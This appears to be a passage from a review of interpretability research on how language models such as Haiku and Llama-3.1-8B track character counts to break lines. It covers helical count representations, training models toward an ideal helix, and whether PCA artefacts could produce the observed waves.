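A model has to infer the width of wrapped text, so they also tested lengths that the prompt doesn't state. They gave the model several random strings of equal length, each between backticks, and it learned to close the next string at about the same length. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they then replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string near the shorter length. The activations at a closing backtick therefore encode the length of its string, much as those at a newline in Haiku encode the length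 of its line. Because they replaced whole activations, this experiment shows where the length is encoded but not whether the length's position on a curve matters.

The evidence for curves comes from the heads' queries and keys. For strings of 5 to 49 characters, the keys at the closing backticks lie along one curve, and the queries at successive positions in the next string lie along another. In heads 24 and 30, each position best matches a key for about the same length. In head 28, early positions match keys for longer strings, which fits its early activity. All three heads share a single key matrix, so the differences between them must come from how their queries align the position curve with the same length curve.

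The model also represents lengths similarly in different tasks. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys for word targets, random strings and DNA sequences, and found which length in one task best matched each length in another. The matched lengths fell close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. With invented numbers, if a 5-word target best matched a 20-character string, a 10-word target would match a string of about 40 characters. The same heads can then handle all these tasks, even though the units differ.

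To find more uses, the researchers built probes from the outputs of layer 18's attention heads shortly before the end of a sentence. They ran these probes on 10,000 passages of text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, tweets quoted in news articles and aligned table cells. The researchers chose these examples by hand from summaries written by a language model, so the examples show how varied the uses are but not how often the heads are involved. The researchers also don't report whether removing the three heads harms these tasks, or whether those heads break lines in wrapped prose.

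### Training a model toward an ideal helix

If a clean curve helps a model count, making the curve cleaner should improve its line breaks. Todd and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 5, where their count probe worked best. They first checked that the model uses the curve there. Removing the three principal components that contain most of the curve raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions made no difference, but this is a lenient comparison because random directions usually carry much less activity.

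They then defined an ideal helix, which places each count c at

u(c) = (cos(2πc/155), sin(2πc/155), c/155)

A count of 42, for example, is about 98° around the helix and 27% of the way up. Three linear probes, one for each coordinate, read a position on the helix from the model's activations. Todd and colleagues call this three-dimensional readout the *helix frame*.

To move the model toward the helix, they trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, in layers 0 to 5 and left the original weights unchanged. Let m(c) be the average position of all tokens with count c in the helix frame, and t(c) the ideal position after they had turned and scaled the helix to match the model's own curve. The training minimises

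loss = average over c of |m(c) − t(c)|² / r₀² + (σ/σ₀ − 0.5)²

where r₀ measures the size of the original curve, σ is the scatter of individual tokens around their averages, and σ₀ is that scatter before training. The first term moves the averages onto the helix, and the second aims to halve the scatter. Nothing in this loss depends on which token the model predicts.

The mean error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. An adapter of the same size, trained in the ordinary way to predict the next token of the same texts, reached 4.6. With five or more earlier lines to go by, the difference between the two was only about 0.4 characters. It is remarkable that training the count alone, without ever rewarding a correct line break, helped this much. But the result by itself doesn't show that the helix was responsible, so Todd and colleagues also tried other targets:

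| What the adapter learned | Mean error in characters |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix in the helix frame | 7.3 |
| The count as a plain number, read by one probe | 7.9 |
| Only the circular part of the helix | 8.2 |
| Counts evenly spaced along a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages in the helix frame, scaled up | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the first three principal components | 13.2 |

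Training a single probe to output the right number gave a 5.6-character improvement, about 90 percent of what the helix gave. A helix in three random dimensions gave nearly half. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the model represent the count more accurately, and using a helix added 0.6 characters. Shape mattered more in another experiment in the same study, in which the model had to work out which month comes a given number of months after another. Ideal circles raised its accuracy from 36 to 73 percent, compared with about 60 percent for straight lines.

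The fit to the helix doesn't predict how well a model breaks lines either. For counts from 20 to 150, the ideal helix accounted for 69 percent of the variation among tokens in the original model and 93 percent after helix training. The model given ordinary fine-tuning made the smallest errors, though the helix accounted for only 73 percent of the variation in it.

Both kinds of training also made the model less likely to break a line 40 to 100 characters too early. The original model rarely made these mistakes, but they raised its average error considerably, so a large part of the improvement has little to do with distinguishing 41 from 42. Helix training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 64.9 percent.

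### Why the improved helix was not enough

Todd and colleagues next copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model at layer 5. The error fell from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, about a tenth of the improvement from helix training. Copying the coordinates from the model with ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the error to 12.9.

The rest of the improvement must be in other parts of the layer-5 activations. The adapter changed nothing above layer 5, and copying the complete layer-5 activations gave the full improvement to 7.3 characters. The researchers then copied only the directions in which the trained and original activations differed most. Copying the top 64 gave no improvement, but copying the top 1,024, a quarter of all dimensions, recovered 68 percent of it.

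They don't identify what these other dimensions represent. In the months experiment, the useful change outside the trained coordinates was mainly a clearer representation of the answer, the sum of the two numbers. Here, too, the training may have improved another representation, such as that of the line lengths on the newline tokens, which the model also has to measure by counting characters. This would help with line breaks, but a patch to the three count coordinates could miss it.

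A further experiment shows that the original model doesn't store its count mainly in the helix frame. Removing the frame hardly changed the error at widths up to 150, but increased it at larger widths. By contrast, removing the first three principal components had tripled the error at a width of 150.

The two results are compatible, because a probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the activations vary. A probe may point partly away from the signal to avoid noise. Suppose the activations vary with the count along one direction, and the probe's direction is 60° away. Removing the probe's direction leaves a signal with sin 60° = 87 percent of its original strength, which later layers can still read. A probe can therefore read the count accurately and still miss most of what the model uses.

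The ideal helix also stops fitting when lines get longer. For counts from 20 to 300, it accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in the original model and 34 percent after helix training. The formula predicts a second turn after 155 characters, but the activations don't show one in these three dimensions. Both adapters still improved line breaks most at large widths when the model had seen few earlier lines, so a close match to the helix doesn't explain that improvement.

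An idealised curve with a simple formula can therefore be a useful summary of the average activations over a certain range and still leave out much of what affects the model's line-break predictions. These experiments don't refute the account of Haiku, which relied on curves measured from the model itself and on how particular attention heads transform them.

### Can PCA create the waves?

A more basic objection to all of these curves is that PCA can produce waves from data that contain none, as long as neighbouring points are similar. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this effect, which Shinn had named "phantom oscillations", in neuroscience in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. They point out that many different datasets share the same slow changes and so produce similar principal components. A plot of those components may look meaningful without showing how the data arose.

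Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for an extreme case. A random walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time, so it has no cycle of any kind. But for a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions, the k-th principal component at step t is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

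and accounts for a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component is half a wave, the second is a full wave, the third is one and a half waves, and so on. The proof relies on circulant matrices, just like the derivation of ringing by Gurnee and colleagues.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which is about a network trained on nuclear physics, describes the typical signs of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. The network's representations of proton numbers also separate even from odd numbers. Smoothness alone wouldn't produce that separation, since it puts each number next to its neighbours. The PCA plots of the count curves show no comparable detail.

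The share of variance in a few components is also weak evidence. By the formula above, a random walk has 83 percent of its variance in the first three components and 91 percent in the first six, only slightly less than Haiku's 95 percent in six.

The fitted period of the helix is even more suspicious. T-Tech measured how the angle in the first two components changes with the count, fitted a straight line, and calculated that a full turn would take 154.7 characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. The article gives these periods in tokens, but its positions are in characters. T-Tech notes that the periods roughly equal the wrapping width of 150. Todd and colleagues also got about 155, but they used the same Llama model and the same width, so their result is not independent support.

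When the same procedure is applied to the random-walk formula with 150 steps, the angle always turns in the same direction, and the fitted period is about 184 steps with an R² of 0.98. With 100 steps, the period would be about 123. T-Tech's fits for the three models have an R² between 0.93 and 0.98, no better than the random walk's, so a good fit doesn't show that a model has a real cycle. The open models' curves turn somewhat faster than a random walk, but their period probably also depends on the range of counts in the data. The lack of a second turn beyond 150 characters also suggests this. A simple test would be to wrap the text at 100 characters and see whether the period shrinks, but neither group reports doing this.

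T-Tech also found that the curve turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference has no meaning, because PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, and reversing one sign reverses the direction.

### What the causal tests and the weights add

The objection makes the helical shape less informative, but it doesn't remove the count information. If the averages for 42 and 43 are close together and both are far from the average for 100, the activations distinguish these counts regardless of how PCA changes the plot. The remaining question is whether the model uses this information.

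Causal tests help to answer it. Substituting another count's average in Haiku's six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line, and removing three components in Llama-3.1-8B greatly increased its errors. A projection artefact in a plot could not have these effects. But the same tests would also succeed if the counts lay on some other smooth curve in the same subspace, so they support the claim that the model uses the count but provide little evidence about whether the waves matter.

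Ringing is better evidence of a special shape, because Gurnee and colleagues saw it in the cosine similarities between vectors as well as in PCA plots. A long random walk in many dimensions doesn't show this pattern, because the similarity never becomes positive again once it has turned negative. The ringing that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama is less conclusive, because they describe only a slight rise after subtracting the mean, and a random walk can produce that too. If we subtract the mean from a random walk, the similarity to its first point falls to about −0.61 and then rises to −0.5 at the end.

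The strongest reply is that the weights of Haiku's boundary heads line up the count curve with the width curve at a particular offset, while those of a random head in the same layer do not. Smoothness could explain why each curve has waves, but not why a head's weights match each count with a slightly larger width. For most strongly bent curves, no matrix can slide the curve along itself, so the comparison depends on a more specific property than smoothness.

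No study has yet shown that an open model uses the whole sequence of steps to break a line. Llama-3.1-8B has a count curve and breaks lines much worse when researchers remove it, but Todd and colleagues didn't look for heads that compare it with a width curve. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has heads with aligned curves, but Dunefsky and colleagues tested them on sentences and strings, and they don't report a comparison with a random head. The models clearly share ways of representing lengths, and probably a way of comparing them.
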